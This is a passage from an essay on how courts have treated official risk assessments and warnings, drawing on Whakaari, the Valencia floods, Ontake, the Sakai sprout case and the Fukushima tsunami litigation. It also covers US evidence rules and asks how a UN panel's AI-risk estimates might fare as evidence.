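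None of this concerned the day of the disaster, when no GNS staff or contractors were on Whakaari, so press accounts that say a court punished GNS "over the eruption" are misleading. The conviction is still a warning to any body that keeps a more precise assessment for itself than it gives to others, although GNS owed its contractors a duty that it did not owe the general public. The proceedings were also expensive. They ran for more than three years, and GNS said the charges had badly affected its resources, according to Research Professional News' *Geoscience agency says charges over volcanic eruption have had a major impact*.

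### Valencia's late alert

On 29 October 2024 floods hit towns around Valencia in eastern Spain. The regional government sent a warning to mobile phones at 8.11 pm, when many streets were already under water. By early December 2026 the judicial count had reached 234 deaths in the province, according to Europa Press' *La alcaldesa de Benetússer afirma a la jueza de la dana* (2026). Eleven people died in Benetússer, most of them trapped in garages. The town's mayor testified that the water in her streets was a metre and a half deep when the message came.

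Judge Nuria Ruiz Tobarra is investigating Salomé Pradas, then the regional minister responsible for emergencies, and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso, for negligent homicide and injury. Nobody has yet stood trial. By late October 2026 Ruiz had issued 588 rulings, and the investigation could run until 30 April 2027, according to Europa Press' *Proceso judicial de la dana* (2026). Her findings are provisional but have grown firmer. In October she wrote that there were clear signs that the deaths in the La Torre district could have been avoided if Pradas and Argüeso had done their jobs, as El Salto's *La jueza de la dana apunta a Pradas y Argüeso como posibles* (2026) reported.

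Pradas argues that the national agencies did not give her government enough information to warn people. Ruiz has rejected this, finding that the state weather agency issued its warnings "with sufficient advance notice", according to Ara's *The DANA judge sees "overwhelming evidence" of negligence by Pradas* (DANA is the Spanish term for this kind of storm). The agency's forecasts have become evidence against the officials who received them. Ruiz also refused to treat the president of the river authority as a suspect, and she repeated that position after a Civil Guard report took a different view of the agencies' conduct, according to Ara's *The DANA judge amends a Civil Guard report* (2025). The news site Crónica Económica reported that she had rejected complaints against several technical emergency staff early in the case.

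Most of the delay came after officials knew people were in danger. Ara describes a video of the emergency committee in which a senior official raised the possibility of a lockdown at about 5 pm. The committee decided at 5.45 to send an alert, but its members could not agree on what it should say. They were worried about a reservoir and paid little attention to a ravine overflowing towards the towns south of the city. El Periódico's *La jueza de la dana cree que la "tesis exculpatoria" de Mazón* (2026) reports that Ruiz blamed part of the delay on "absurd legal disquisitions" about whether the government could confine people to their homes, and said officials had not used other ways of warning the public.

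The message's wording matters as well as its timing. It told people to avoid travelling but did not tell them to go upstairs. Lawyers for Carlos Mazón, the region's president at the time, reviewed 42 deaths and argued that, without that instruction, the 8.11 message would not have saved people who died after it went out. Ruiz replied that this argument incriminated Pradas, who had authorised the text. If the case reaches trial, prosecutors will still have to show that an earlier and better message would have changed what each victim did. Billi examined the same question household by household in L'Aquila.

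Mazón has so far avoided investigation for the deaths. He spent part of that afternoon at lunch with a journalist, and Ruiz asked the region's high court to treat him as a suspect, since only that court can investigate a member of the regional parliament. The court refused. Under Spanish criminal law, a person is guilty of causing death by inaction only if the law made that person responsible for preventing it, and emergency law gave that responsibility to Pradas. The court called the idea that Mazón had actively delayed the alert "mere conjecture", according to El Cronista's *El tribunal superior valenciano rechaza investigar a Mazón por la gestión*.

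### When forecasters are wrong and the state is the defendant

Relatives of people who died on Mount Ontake, a volcano in central Japan, sued the government for not raising the alert level before the eruption of 27 September 2014, which left 63 hikers dead or missing. The Japan Meteorological Agency had kept the mountain at level 1, the lowest of five, although its instruments had counted more than 50 volcanic earthquakes a day on 10 and 11 September. The agency's criteria listed 50 a day as one sign that it should consider level 2, at which local authorities close the area around the crater.

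In July 2022 a branch of the Nagano District Court found that the agency had acted unlawfully on 25 September by keeping the alert at level 1 without properly examining signs that the ground might be swelling. But it rejected the families' claim for damages because a proper examination would not necessarily have led to a higher level in the two days left before the eruption. The families appealed, and in October 2024 the Tokyo High Court ruled that the agency had not acted unlawfully. It held that the agency had to weigh several kinds of evidence together, and that its judgement had not been markedly unreasonable.

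The Ontake rulings are relevant to any panel that ties its warnings to published numerical thresholds. The families could cite a specific threshold in their argument, and the lower court concluded from it that the forecasters should have looked harder. The higher court treated it as an aid to judgement, and neither court awarded damages.

American law usually stops such a case earlier. In November 1980, lobstermen from Massachusetts sailed to Georges Bank, a fishing ground far offshore, relying on a forecast of ordinary weather. They met a violent storm, and several of them drowned. The wind sensor on a National Weather Service buoy there had been faulty for months. A trial judge found the government negligent and awarded the families about $1.25 million, but the federal appeals court in Boston reversed the ruling in *Brown v. United States* (1986).

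It relied on the discretionary-function exception. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for the negligence of its employees, much as they would sue a private employer, but Congress excluded any claim based on a discretionary function, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about a polio vaccine, the Supreme Court set out a two-step test for the exception. A judge first asks whether the employee had a choice. If the employee ignored a specific course prescribed by a statute, a regulation or a binding instruction, the exception does not apply. If there was a choice, the judge asks whether it was the kind that involves public policy, such as how to divide a limited budget.

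The appeal judges in *Brown* thought that maintaining the buoy was a matter of policy, because the Weather Service had to decide how many buoys to maintain, how quickly to repair them and how reliable a forecast it could afford. The families' best precedent was *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), in which the Supreme Court let a shipping company sue after the Coast Guard allowed a lighthouse lamp to go out. But mariners expect a lighthouse to be lit, while people know that forecasts are sometimes wrong. The judges did not want every disappointed user of a forecast to be able to challenge the government's spending decisions in court.

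The exception is broad, but it covers only damages claims against the federal government, so it gives private companies no defence and does not prevent criminal prosecution. It would also offer little protection for conduct like Malfanti's, since he had an alert and an instruction to pass it on.

### Paying for a false alarm

Governments have lost more clearly when the claimant was a business. In August 1985 the regional authority in Stuttgart warned consumers about pasta made with spoiled liquid egg and named products from Birkel, one of West Germany's best-known noodle makers. Sales collapsed, and Birkel sued the state of Baden-Württemberg. In 1990 the higher regional court in Stuttgart held that the authority had breached its official duties by naming the products in a public warning without sufficient grounds to consider them a danger to health. The state settled the following year for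 12.8 million marks. The officials did not pay, because the German constitution generally transfers liability for their breaches of duty to the state.

Japan's health ministry lost its case even though its wording was extremely cautious, unlike the Stuttgart authority's, which had been too definite. In the summer of 1996, *E. coli* O157, a bacterium that can cause kidney failure, made thousands of schoolchildren ill in Sakai, near Osaka. Investigators traced the illness to school lunches and began to suspect white radish sprouts from one farm. On 7 August the health minister, Naoto Kan, presented an interim report at a press conference. According to the report, the sprouts could not be identified as the cause but could not be ruled out either.

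Shops across Japan stopped selling radish sprouts. Inspectors did not find the bacterium at the farm. Kan ate a bowl of sprouts in front of television cameras to repair the damage. The growers' association sued in Tokyo and the farm sued in Osaka. The association lost at first, but the Tokyo High Court awarded it and its members damages in 2003. The Osaka courts also found for the farm, and the Supreme Court let both rulings stand in December 2004.

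The hedge "cannot be ruled out" failed partly because it conveyed so little information. Before tests are complete, it is true of almost any food in a school lunch. Listeners could not tell whether the ministry's suspicion was faint or strong, and they reasonably assumed that a minister would not call a press conference about a faint one. The Tokyo judges accepted that the government may publish an unfinished investigation, but they objected to how the minister had done it, because presenting an ambiguous report with such ceremony spread the belief that radish sprouts in general were dangerous.

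The Osaka judges also considered the announcement's purpose. The outbreak had peaked weeks earlier and the suspect batch had left the shops, so announcing a provisional suspicion that day did little to protect consumers. An urgent reason to speak would have strengthened the government's defence.

The government paid damages over a warning that may well have been correct. In its final report that September, the ministry called the sprouts the most likely source, and its epidemiological evidence was considerable.

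The Japanese courts gave the ministry's caveat no more weight than Billi had given Boschi's in L'Aquila. Stating a probability might have helped in either case, but only with an explanation of the evidence. Sprouts would have disappeared from shops just as fast if the ministry had said there was "a 40 per cent chance that the sprouts are to blame". The ministry would have had a stronger case if it had explained how many other foods it was still testing, why it suspected this farm and whether the sprouts then on sale were safe to eat.

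### Scientists, officials and states

Individual scientists have fared better in these cases than the cases' reputation suggests. Italian courts cleared the six L'Aquila experts, the Spanish judge has not pursued forecasters, and SHOA's duty officer, a naval engineer, settled without a verdict. GNS was convicted for how it treated its contractors. But being cleared took years, and a scientist deciding whether to join a panel will consider that as well as the verdict.

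The individuals convicted, De Bernardinis and Malfanti, were officials in the middle of the chain. De Bernardinis had put a false idea into his own words on television, and Malfanti had ignored a written instruction. Most of the people above them avoided conviction, because nobody had written down a comparable duty for them or because the case ended before a ruling. A government could therefore do a good deal to protect its advisers by specifying in writing who passes a warning on, to whom and how fast, though this would also make it easier to convict anyone who failed to follow the procedure.

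All the criminal cases followed deaths and concerned danger that somebody had understated, left out or announced too late. None concerned a false alarm, which usually causes financial losses rather than deaths. In civil court, a false alarm can be easier to sue over than a missing warning. Birkel and the sprout growers could compare their sales figures with the date of an announcement, while the Ontake families had to prove what forecasters would have decided and when. A panel that overestimated the chance of an AI catastrophe would be harder to sue than the Stuttgart authority in the Birkel case, because a global estimate isn't about a particular product. The two situations would be much more alike if the panel gave the estimate for one company's model.

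These cases, like L'Aquila, do not show how often mistaken warnings lead to prosecution, because nobody has counted the ones that led to no claim. They also come from six legal systems with different rules.

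## Rules on using official assessments as evidence

A person who wants to use an assessment panel's report against an AI company must first get a court to consider it. In the United States that can take several rulings, because federal judges keep many documents from juries. Judges in most other legal systems would simply read the report and decide how much weight to give it.

Suppose a UN panel reports a 5 per cent chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will kill at least a thousand people by 2040. Three years later, criminals use one company's model to shut down a regional power grid. Hospital patients die, and their families sue the company in federal court.

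### Relevance and hearsay

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. The families could easily meet that test, because a published warning about attacks of this kind helps show that the company could have foreseen one. The company would have a better chance under Rule 403, which allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Its lawyers would point out that the 5 per cent covers every AI model in the world over more than a decade, and that jurors who hear "United Nations" and "a thousand deaths" may forget this.

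The next objection would be hearsay. An out-of-court statement is hearsay if a party offers it to prove that its contents are true, and courts distrust it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. If the families offer the report only to show that the company had received a warning, it isn't hearsay, and the judge would tell jurors to consider it for that purpose alone. But negligence also depends on how large the danger was, because a reasonable company does more to prevent a 5 per cent chance of disaster than a one-in-a-million chance. To use the report to prove that the danger was that large, the families would need an exception to the hearsay rule.

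### The public-records exception

Rule 803(8) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence provides the most promising hearsay exception for official assessments. In a civil case it admits a public office's "factual findings from a legally authorized investigation", unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy. The reasoning is that officials usually do their duty properly and cannot keep leaving their work to testify about it. In a criminal trial the defendant may use such findings against the government, but prosecutors may not use this rule to admit them against the defendant.

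In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), the Supreme Court decided how broadly to read the term "factual findings". A Navy training plane had crashed in 1982, killing instructor Barbara Rainey and her student. Their spouses sued the manufacturer, claiming that a fuel system fault had cut the engine's power. The manufacturer blamed the pilots. The Navy's investigator had written that it was almost impossible to determine exactly what happened, but that the most probable cause was the pilots' failure to keep a proper interval from another aircraft. The trial judge let the jury see this opinion, and the jury found for the manufacturer.

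An appeals court held that the rule covered facts but not opinions. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that an investigator's conclusion is admissible if it is based on a factual investigation and is trustworthy. To assess trustworthiness, judges consider how promptly the office investigated, how skilled its investigators were, whether it held a hearing, and whether it had a motive to favour one side.

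The Navy investigator's "most probable cause" in *Beech Aircraft* was a judgement about probability, so the ruling helps a party who wants to use a panel's estimate. But the investigator was explaining a past crash and had wreckage to examine. A company would argue that a forecast about 2040 is not a finding of fact, and the ruling doesn't settle that.

### Would a UN panel count as a public office?

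The rule does not define "public office". Federal courts have admitted findings by foreign governments under it, so the office does not have to be American, but admitting an international panel's findings would extend the rule further. The families would argue that governments created the panel through the General Assembly, appointed its members and gave them a duty to report. The company would reply that forty outside experts hold no office, and that reviewing published research is not an investigation. The families probably have the better argument about the office, since the rule depends on trust in people with a public duty. They would find it harder to show that a literature review was an investigation.

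Courts also consider whether a document states an agency's final findings. In *City of New York v. Pullman* (1981), a dispute over defective subway cars, a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a government report partly because it was an interim staff document. In *Smith v. Isuzu Motors* (1998), another court excluded memos by individual staff members of the US road safety agency because they did not represent the agency's own findings. A lawyer could cite *Pullman* to argue against admitting the UN panel's 2026 report, which has "Preliminary" in its title, and *Smith* to argue against admitting Bengio's remark at the press launch.

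If a panel's report quotes the median answer from a survey of forecasters, the report is one out-of-court statement and the forecasters' answers are another, and each needs its own hearsay exception. An exception for the answers is harder to justify because the forecasters had no public duty to report anything. Attributing a number to a survey, as the *International AI Safety Report* did, may therefore protect third parties as well as authors, because claimants would struggle to use the number as proof of how great the danger was. The number would still show that the company had notice of the risk.

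If the judge decided that the panel was not a public office, the families would have other options. Rule 803(18) lets a lawyer read aloud from a publication that an expert witness relies on, once someone establishes it as a reliable authority, but jurors do not receive the text as an exhibit. Rule 807 admits other hearsay that is sufficiently trustworthy and more useful than anything else the party could reasonably obtain. If the company had repeated the 5 per cent estimate as its own view in a safety document, the families could offer that document as the company's statement, which the hearsay rule does not exclude.

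### Experts who rely on the report

The families would need an expert in any case, because a report about AI in general cannot show that this company's model helped to cause this blackout. Under Rule 703, the expert may rely on inadmissible material if others in the field would reasonably do so. But the judge will usually stop the expert from telling the jury what that material says, so the families can't easily use the expert to get around the hearsay rule.

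Rule 702 governs the expert's own opinion. Since a 2023 amendment, its text has required the party calling an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. The judge's role as gatekeeper comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). In that case, two families blamed their children's limb defects on Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug the mothers had taken during pregnancy. Merrell Dow's expert had reviewed more than thirty published studies and found none showing that the drug caused birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal experiments, chemical comparisons and new analyses of the published data.

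The lower courts excluded those experts because other scientists did not generally accept their methods. The Supreme Court replaced that standard with a broader one, telling judges to consider whether the theory can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, and how widely the field accepts it. The families lost again when the appeals court applied the new standard in 1995.

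An expert who testified that the chance of an AI catastrophe was 5 per cent would do badly on most of these points. Nobody can check a forecast for 2040 in 2030, and there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate an error rate. General acceptance would also be hard to show, since Bengio and colleagues reported that expert opinion on loss of control varies greatly. The panel's review process would help, but judges often exclude an expert who only repeats someone else's conclusion.

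In an American court, the UN panel's figure of up to 84 per cent for attacks on AI coding tools would be much stronger evidence than an estimate of catastrophe, because a defence expert could rerun the attacks. A panel's narrow, measured findings are therefore likely to be more useful to claimants.

### Courts that weigh everything

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has few rules that exclude evidence. Its judges instead decide how much weight to give each document. In the genocide case *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), they considered who had produced each report, by what process, and what kind of statement it contained. They gave considerable authority to the UN Secretary-General's report on the fall of Srebrenica because independent people had prepared it carefully from a range of sources. In an earlier case between the Democratic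 Republic of the Congo and Uganda (2005), the court said it would treat with caution any evidence prepared specially for the case or drawn from a single source.

By those standards, a UN panel's report would start as strong evidence in a claim that a state had failed to exercise due diligence over AI. The court also relied on reports by the UN's climate panel in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. A probability given without an explanation of how the panel reached it would likely carry less weight than a plainly worded finding supported by evidence.

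Most civil-law systems, including those of France, Germany and Italy, also leave the weight of most evidence to the judge. German civil judges decide according to their own conviction and must give reasons, often after hearing a court-appointed expert. Civil-law systems have less need for exclusionary rules because they aren't trying to keep unreliable material from a jury. In the L'Aquila trial, Judge Billi could quote Boschi's 1995 paper against him without finding an exception like Rule 803(8). But a court that admits everything depends heavily on how well the judge reads the evidence, and Billi left out the paper's caveat.

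### Keeping accident reports out of court

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents and publishes its view of the probable cause. In 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), Congress barred the use of any part of a Board report on an accident as evidence in a damages suit over a matter that the report mentions.

The ban covers the Board's own reports but not the factual reports its investigators write. The Board's regulations distinguish the two, and a federal appeals court confirmed in *Chiron v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1999) that litigants may use the investigators' reports. Jurors can therefore learn, for example, that a bolt had cracked, but not that the Board blamed the crash on it. The statute didn't apply in *Beech Aircraft* because that case concerned a Navy investigation. Four years after that ruling, Congress also barred courts from considering military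 investigators' opinions about the cause of an aircraft accident, so a similar case might end differently today.

The main argument for exclusion is that it encourages candour. The Board relies on airlines and manufacturers to supply engineers for its investigations, and it keeps their lawyers out. Engineers would speak less freely if the Board's conclusion could be used against their employer in court, which might make the next crash harder to prevent. Exclusion also stops jurors from treating a safety agency's opinion as a verdict on fault.

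Excluding the agency's conclusions from trial mostly hurts the injured. Families must pay experts to work out what a public agency has already found, while the manufacturer's engineers took part in the investigation. The families' lawyers can still read the published report and build a case around it, but the jury never hears the most independent opinion available.

The English Court of Appeal considered the candour argument in *Rogers v. Hoyle* (2014). A passenger had died in a vintage biplane, and his family wanted to use the official accident report against the pilot. The transport secretary and the airlines' trade association intervened, warning that this could harm future investigations. The court admitted the report and left the trial judge to decide how much weight to give it. Candour is a plausible reason to exclude such reports, but the ruling shows that a court can recognise the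 concern and still decide that the evidence matters more.

A legislature could give AI assessments the same protection. The case for this would be weak if the panel writing them used only published papers, because nobody would have told it anything in confidence. It would be stronger if companies gave the panel unpublished records of accidents and near misses. But excluding the assessments from evidence would also reduce the pressure on companies to act on what the panel publishes.

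### The dispute over the judges' manual

Judges who apply *Daubert* seldom have scientific training. A study of the federal courts that Congress ordered in 1988 led to the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, as Pielke recounts in *Who Actually Wrote the Climate Manual for Federal Judges*. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research and education agency, published the first edition in 1994. It now produces the manual with the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The fourth edition appeared on 31 December 2025 and ran to 1,682 pages, according to ProPublica. It included new chapters on AI and climate science.

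Jessica Wentz, of Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, and Radley Horton, a Columbia climate scientist, wrote the climate chapter. On 29 January 2026, 27 Republican state attorneys general demanded its withdrawal, writing that it "places a thumb on one side of the scale" in pending lawsuits against oil companies (Bloomberg Government, *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash*, 2026). Judge Robin Rosenberg, director of the Federal Judicial Center, replied on 6 February with a single sentence saying that the Center had omitted the chapter, and gave no reason.

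The attorneys general objected to calibrated language in particular. Columbia Law School's *Defending the Climate Science Reference Guide*, by the chapter's authors, says the letter listed "extremely likely" and "virtually certain" among its examples of "conclusive opinions on matters of serious dispute". On the UN climate panel's scale, those terms mean probabilities of at least 95 and 99 per cent, so they acknowledge some doubt, but the attorneys general still accused the chapter of taking sides.

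The best argument for removing the climate science chapter is that judges must not research the disputed facts of a pending case on their own, because the parties cannot challenge what they never see. This argument does not depend on whether the science is right. Schachtman (2026), a lawyer, made it in his commentary *The FJC Retracts Climate Science Chapter in New Reference Manual*, though he admitted that he had not read the chapter. Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge who defended the chapter, unintentionally supported him. She told Eos that removing it was "outrageous", but also that she had used the manual to supplement "and sometimes to supplant" what lawyers told her.

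David Faigman, a law school dean, answered that the manual provides background that goes beyond any single case. Its chapters on DNA and epidemiology do the same, so Schachtman's objection would also count against them unless the climate chapter was unusually partisan. The attorneys general said it was, and complained that its authors had apparently consulted no dissenting experts, such as those who wrote a sceptical Energy Department report. Faigman replied that a chapter on measles vaccines would not need to include opponents of vaccination.

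Wentz told ProPublica that the major climate lawsuits she knew of concerned the companies' responsibility and did not dispute the science of warming. This is a good defence of the basic science but a weaker one of the pages on attribution, the research that connects particular harms to emissions, because litigants do argue about that research. Revising those pages and keeping the rest would have been a narrower remedy.

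E-mails about the drafting of the chapter have since strengthened the critics' case. The House Judiciary Committee's Republican-led staff published them on 30 September, and Pielke describes them at length in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies*. The Academies had first invited Michael Burger, who directs the Sabin Center and also works with a law firm that represents cities and counties suing oil companies. In March 2023 the committee overseeing the manual decided that he should not be an author because of that work. The next day Burger told Wentz and Horton that he would keep contributing "behind the scenes", and Wentz later circulated a draft containing his edits.

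Pielke, a longstanding critic of the chapter, calls this ghost authorship. Wentz had written in March 2026 that Burger wrote none of the text, and that the passages adapted from an article she, Horton and Burger had published together came from sections she and Horton had written. Edits alone do not disprove her account. But the committee had excluded Burger to protect the chapter's reputation for objectivity, and his continued involvement defeated that purpose. An AI panel whose members advise litigants could expect its opponents to look for similar e-mails.

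The Academies at first kept the chapter on their website. In a February letter from the Montana Department of Justice (2026), attorneys general from 21 states pressed them to remove it. Republican officials then turned to the Academies' funding, as Clark (2026) reports in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*. In March, a group of attorneys general asked the Trump administration to revoke federal grants; in May, House Republicans raised a possible ban on all federal funding; and in July, President Trump ordered officials to examine the Academies' contracts and grants.

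On 7 August the Academies withdrew the chapter pending an independent review. The National Academy of Sciences' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) said the review would examine the process behind the chapter and "not the validity of climate science". Later that month a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026) warned of a "performative whitewashing". The National Academy of Sciences announced the start of the review on 15 October. House Judiciary Committee Republicans' *A Climate of Bias* (2026) announced a hearing on environmental activists' influence over judges.

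Neither withdrawal changed the rules of evidence. A lawyer can still offer a climate assessment under Rule 803(8) or call an expert who relies on it. But a judge deciding whether that expert's methods are reliable will now depend more on the two sides' paid witnesses.

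## Judgments that turned on a stated probability

On 31 July 2002, a Japanese government committee published the probability of an earthquake whose tsunami could flood the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. A larger tsunami wrecked the plant in March 2011. For the next fourteen years, Japanese courts disagreed about what the government and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had been required to do in response to the published probability. In Germany, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm dismissed a climate claim in May 2025, largely because the probability an expert gave was too low to support the claim.

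### Three earthquakes in 400 years

The committee belonged to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion (地震調査研究推進本部), the state body that evaluates earthquake risks for all of Japan. Its *三陸沖から房総沖にかけての地震活動の長期評価について* (2002) covers the sea floor along the Japan Trench, off the north-east coast. It discusses tsunami earthquakes, in which a fault slips so slowly that people on land may feel only weak shaking before a very large wave arrives. A tsunami earthquake in 1896 killed about 22,000 people.

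The committee counted three tsunami earthquakes along 800 km of the trench in about 400 years, or one every 133 years. It assumed that the next was equally likely in any year, and estimated the chance of another at about 20 per cent within 30 years and 30 per cent within 50. Each earthquake breaks only about 200 km of the trench, so the committee divided the rate by four for any particular stretch, such as the one off Fukushima, which gave a chance of about 6 per cent within 30 years.

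None of the three earthquakes had happened off Fukushima. The committee reasoned that the plate boundary has the same structure along the whole trench, so a similar earthquake could happen anywhere along it. Much of the later litigation concerned this inference. The committee warned on the first page of its report that there were too few historical data to give exact probabilities and magnitudes, and asked readers to keep this in mind when planning for disasters.

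Less than four weeks later, a government policy committee discussed whether readers also needed to know how precise such assessments were, according to 地震調査委員会's *長期評価の信頼度について*. The earthquake committee then began grading the reliability of its estimates from A (high) to D (low), using the criteria in 地震調査委員会's *プレートの沈み込みに伴う大地震に関する長期評価の信頼度について*. It gave the tsunami earthquake an A for size but a C ("somewhat low") for place and probability. It gave earthquakes off neighbouring Miyagi, where it knew of six, an A on all three.

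A C for probability means that the committee had only two to four past events to count, and that new findings could change the figure a great deal in either direction. It does not mean that the danger is small. With three events in 400 years, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of another in the next 30 years runs from about 5 to 48 per cent. The committee repeated the figures of 20 and 6 per cent in March 2009, this time with the grades beside them, in 地震調査研究推進本部's *三陸沖から房総沖にかけての地震活動の長期評価の一部改訂について* (2009).

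### From 30 years to one

To compare probabilities over different periods, suppose that the chance of an earthquake in any one year is *p* and never changes. The chance of a year without an earthquake is then 1 − *p*, and the chance of 30 such years in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. If an earthquake has a 20 per cent chance of happening within 30 years, then (1 − *p*)³⁰ is 0.8, so *p* is 1 − 0.8^(1/30), or about 0.74 per cent a year. Dividing 20 by 30 gives 0.67 per cent, which is slightly too low because it doesn't account for the chance of two earthquakes in the same 30 years.

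The 6 per cent probability for the stretch off Fukushima works out to about 0.2 per cent a year by the same method. The committee's table gives about 7 per cent for a reactor that runs for 40 years. If an executive postpones a decision by three years, the chance of an earthquake during the delay is about 0.6 per cent. Lawyers for the victims would naturally quote the 40-year figure and lawyers for the executive the three-year one, and both would be reporting the forecast correctly.

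The conversion works only if the yearly chance stays constant. A 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe over 14 years averages about 0.37 per cent a year, but the yearly chance might start much lower and end much higher. If a panel published only the total, lawyers would be left to argue about how much of it applied to the year in which a company acted. Publishing figures for several dates would settle most of that argument.

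### A 15.7-metre wave on paper

In 2006 Japan's nuclear regulators told operators to recheck their plants against new guidelines, which required operators to consider even extremely rare tsunamis. TEPCO asked an affiliated company to work out what the 2002 assessment meant for Fukushima Daiichi. The affiliate simulated the tsunami that would follow if the fault behind the 1896 earthquake lay off Fukushima, and ran many variations.

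A tsunami calculation reported in about April 2008 showed that water could reach 15.707 metres above sea level at the south-east edge of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant site. The main buildings stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. The water would be about 2.6 metres deep beside the Unit 4 reactor building, but on the east side the wave would not rise above the level of the site. These figures come from the Supreme Court of Japan's *2021(Ju)342* (2022), the judgment in a suit by residents against the state.

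TEPCO's civil engineers proposed countermeasures that summer. In July Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided instead to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study whether the estimate was sound, and his superior, Ichiro Takekuro, agreed in August. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* reports that Chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata and President Masataka Shimizu heard at a meeting in February 2009 that a tsunami of about 14 metres could hit the plant. The company was still waiting for the society's research when the tsunami came.

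The earthquake of 11 March 2011 was far larger than the committee had forecast, with a magnitude of 9.1 rather than about 8.2 on the scale that measures earthquakes by their tsunamis. The water came from the east as well as the south-east and was up to 5.5 metres deep around the main buildings. It knocked out the emergency power, and three reactors melted down. The tsunami was therefore not the one TEPCO had calculated, and every court had to decide how much that difference mattered.

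### The state wins on causation

Japanese law makes nuclear operators liable without proof of fault, so TEPCO could not avoid paying victims by disputing the forecast. Residents who sued the state had to prove fault, and they argued that the economy minister should have read the 2002 assessment, had someone calculate the size of the possible tsunami, and ordered TEPCO to protect the plant.

The Sendai High Court agreed in 2020. It found that by the end of 2002 the minister could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the site, and should have acted by the end of 2006. High courts had ruled against the state in three of the four cases that reached the Supreme Court together, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association.

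On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled for the state by three votes to one. The majority based its decision on causation and did not decide whether the accident was foreseeable. It considered what TEPCO would have built if the minister had acted on the assessment. Because operators used seawalls to keep out the sea before 2011, the majority concluded that TEPCO would probably have built one to stop the wave in the 2008 estimate, mainly on the south-east side, and that the actual tsunami would probably have flooded the site anyway.

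The majority also called the 2008 estimate of 15.7 metres reasonable and said that it corresponded to the worst scenario imaginable at the time. This helped the state, because if the estimate was already cautious, nobody had a duty to prepare for anything bigger.

Justice Hiroyuki Kanno, who agreed with the result, addressed foreseeability more directly, writing that the government could have foreseen at most the tsunami in the assessment. He added that both TEPCO and the state had been "excessively slow" to check the forecast and consider protection, but he thought the state was not liable because the earthquake was too large.

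This reasoning favours a regulator when the disaster is worse than the official forecast. To prevent that, Justice Koichi Kusano, who also joined the majority, suggested asking whether the forecast earthquake would have caused a similar accident. If so, a court might hold the state liable for the damage even though the real earthquake was larger. Kusano then went through the plant reactor by reactor. The state would have won under his test too, because he concluded that the weaker shaking would probably have left the outside power supply working, and that workers could have kept the three running reactors cool or restored their power in time.

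The same gap between forecast and event could arise if an AI panel gave a probability for an AI-assisted cyberattack that kills a thousand people, and an attack then killed fifty thousand. A regulator that had ignored the warning could argue that the precautions it should have ordered would not have stopped an attack on that scale. That argument would be harder to make if the panel had also published estimates for larger attacks.

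### The executives in criminal and civil court

Public prosecutors declined to charge anyone at TEPCO. A citizens' review panel twice voted to prosecute, so court-appointed lawyers brought a case against Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto over the deaths of 44 people, mostly elderly patients whom the authorities had evacuated. The lawyers asked for five-year prison sentences.

The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three former TEPCO executives in September 2019. According to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*, Judge Kenichi Nagafuchi accepted that they might have known of the risk of a major tsunami, but doubted that TEPCO could have finished protective work in time. The prosecution argued that the company could have shut the plant down while it built defences. The judge thought a shutdown would have harmed the public, since TEPCO was responsible for supplying electricity,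 and that no operator could run a plant if it had to guard against every possible tsunami.

He also doubted that the 2002 assessment was objectively reliable, according to *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, an account by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power. The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024, and the Supreme Court made the other two acquittals final on 5 March 2025. Newsday reported that the Supreme Court agreed the assessment was not reliable enough for TEPCO's officials to predict a tsunami of that size.

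Shareholders had also sued the executives on TEPCO's behalf to recover its losses from the accident. On 13 July 2022, less than a month after the Supreme Court cleared the state, the Tokyo District Court ordered Katsumata, Shimizu, Takekuro and Muto to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen, then about $97 billion. Nuclear Engineering International described it as probably the largest award ever made by a Japanese court.

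Judge Yoshihide Asakura, who had visited the plant, held that the 2002 assessment had "considerable scientific reliability" and that it was unforgivable for Muto to do nothing while the engineering society studied the matter. He found that, instead of building a seawall, TEPCO could have made the main buildings and equipment rooms watertight in about two years, and Muto had postponed action more than two and a half years before the disaster.

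The Tokyo High Court reversed the order on 6 June 2025. Judge Toshikazu Kino said that TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that the assessment was not a sufficient basis to start building defences quickly, so the executives had no legal duty to do so. He held that the tsunami was not foreseeable. Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, called the decision contradictory and said he would take the case to the Supreme Court.

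### Proof, engineering and seismology

The standard of proof explains part of the difference between the acquittals and the 2022 order. A Japanese criminal court must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt, while a civil court needs only to find a fact highly probable. A judge who was fairly confident that watertight doors would have saved the reactors could therefore hold an executive liable for damages but acquit him in a criminal trial.

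The district court and the high court heard the same claim about the same document under the same civil standard, so none of these can explain why the order was reversed. Asakura thought the forecast was good enough to compel action, and Kino did not. They disagreed about how much scientific support a forecast needs before a company must spend money in response.

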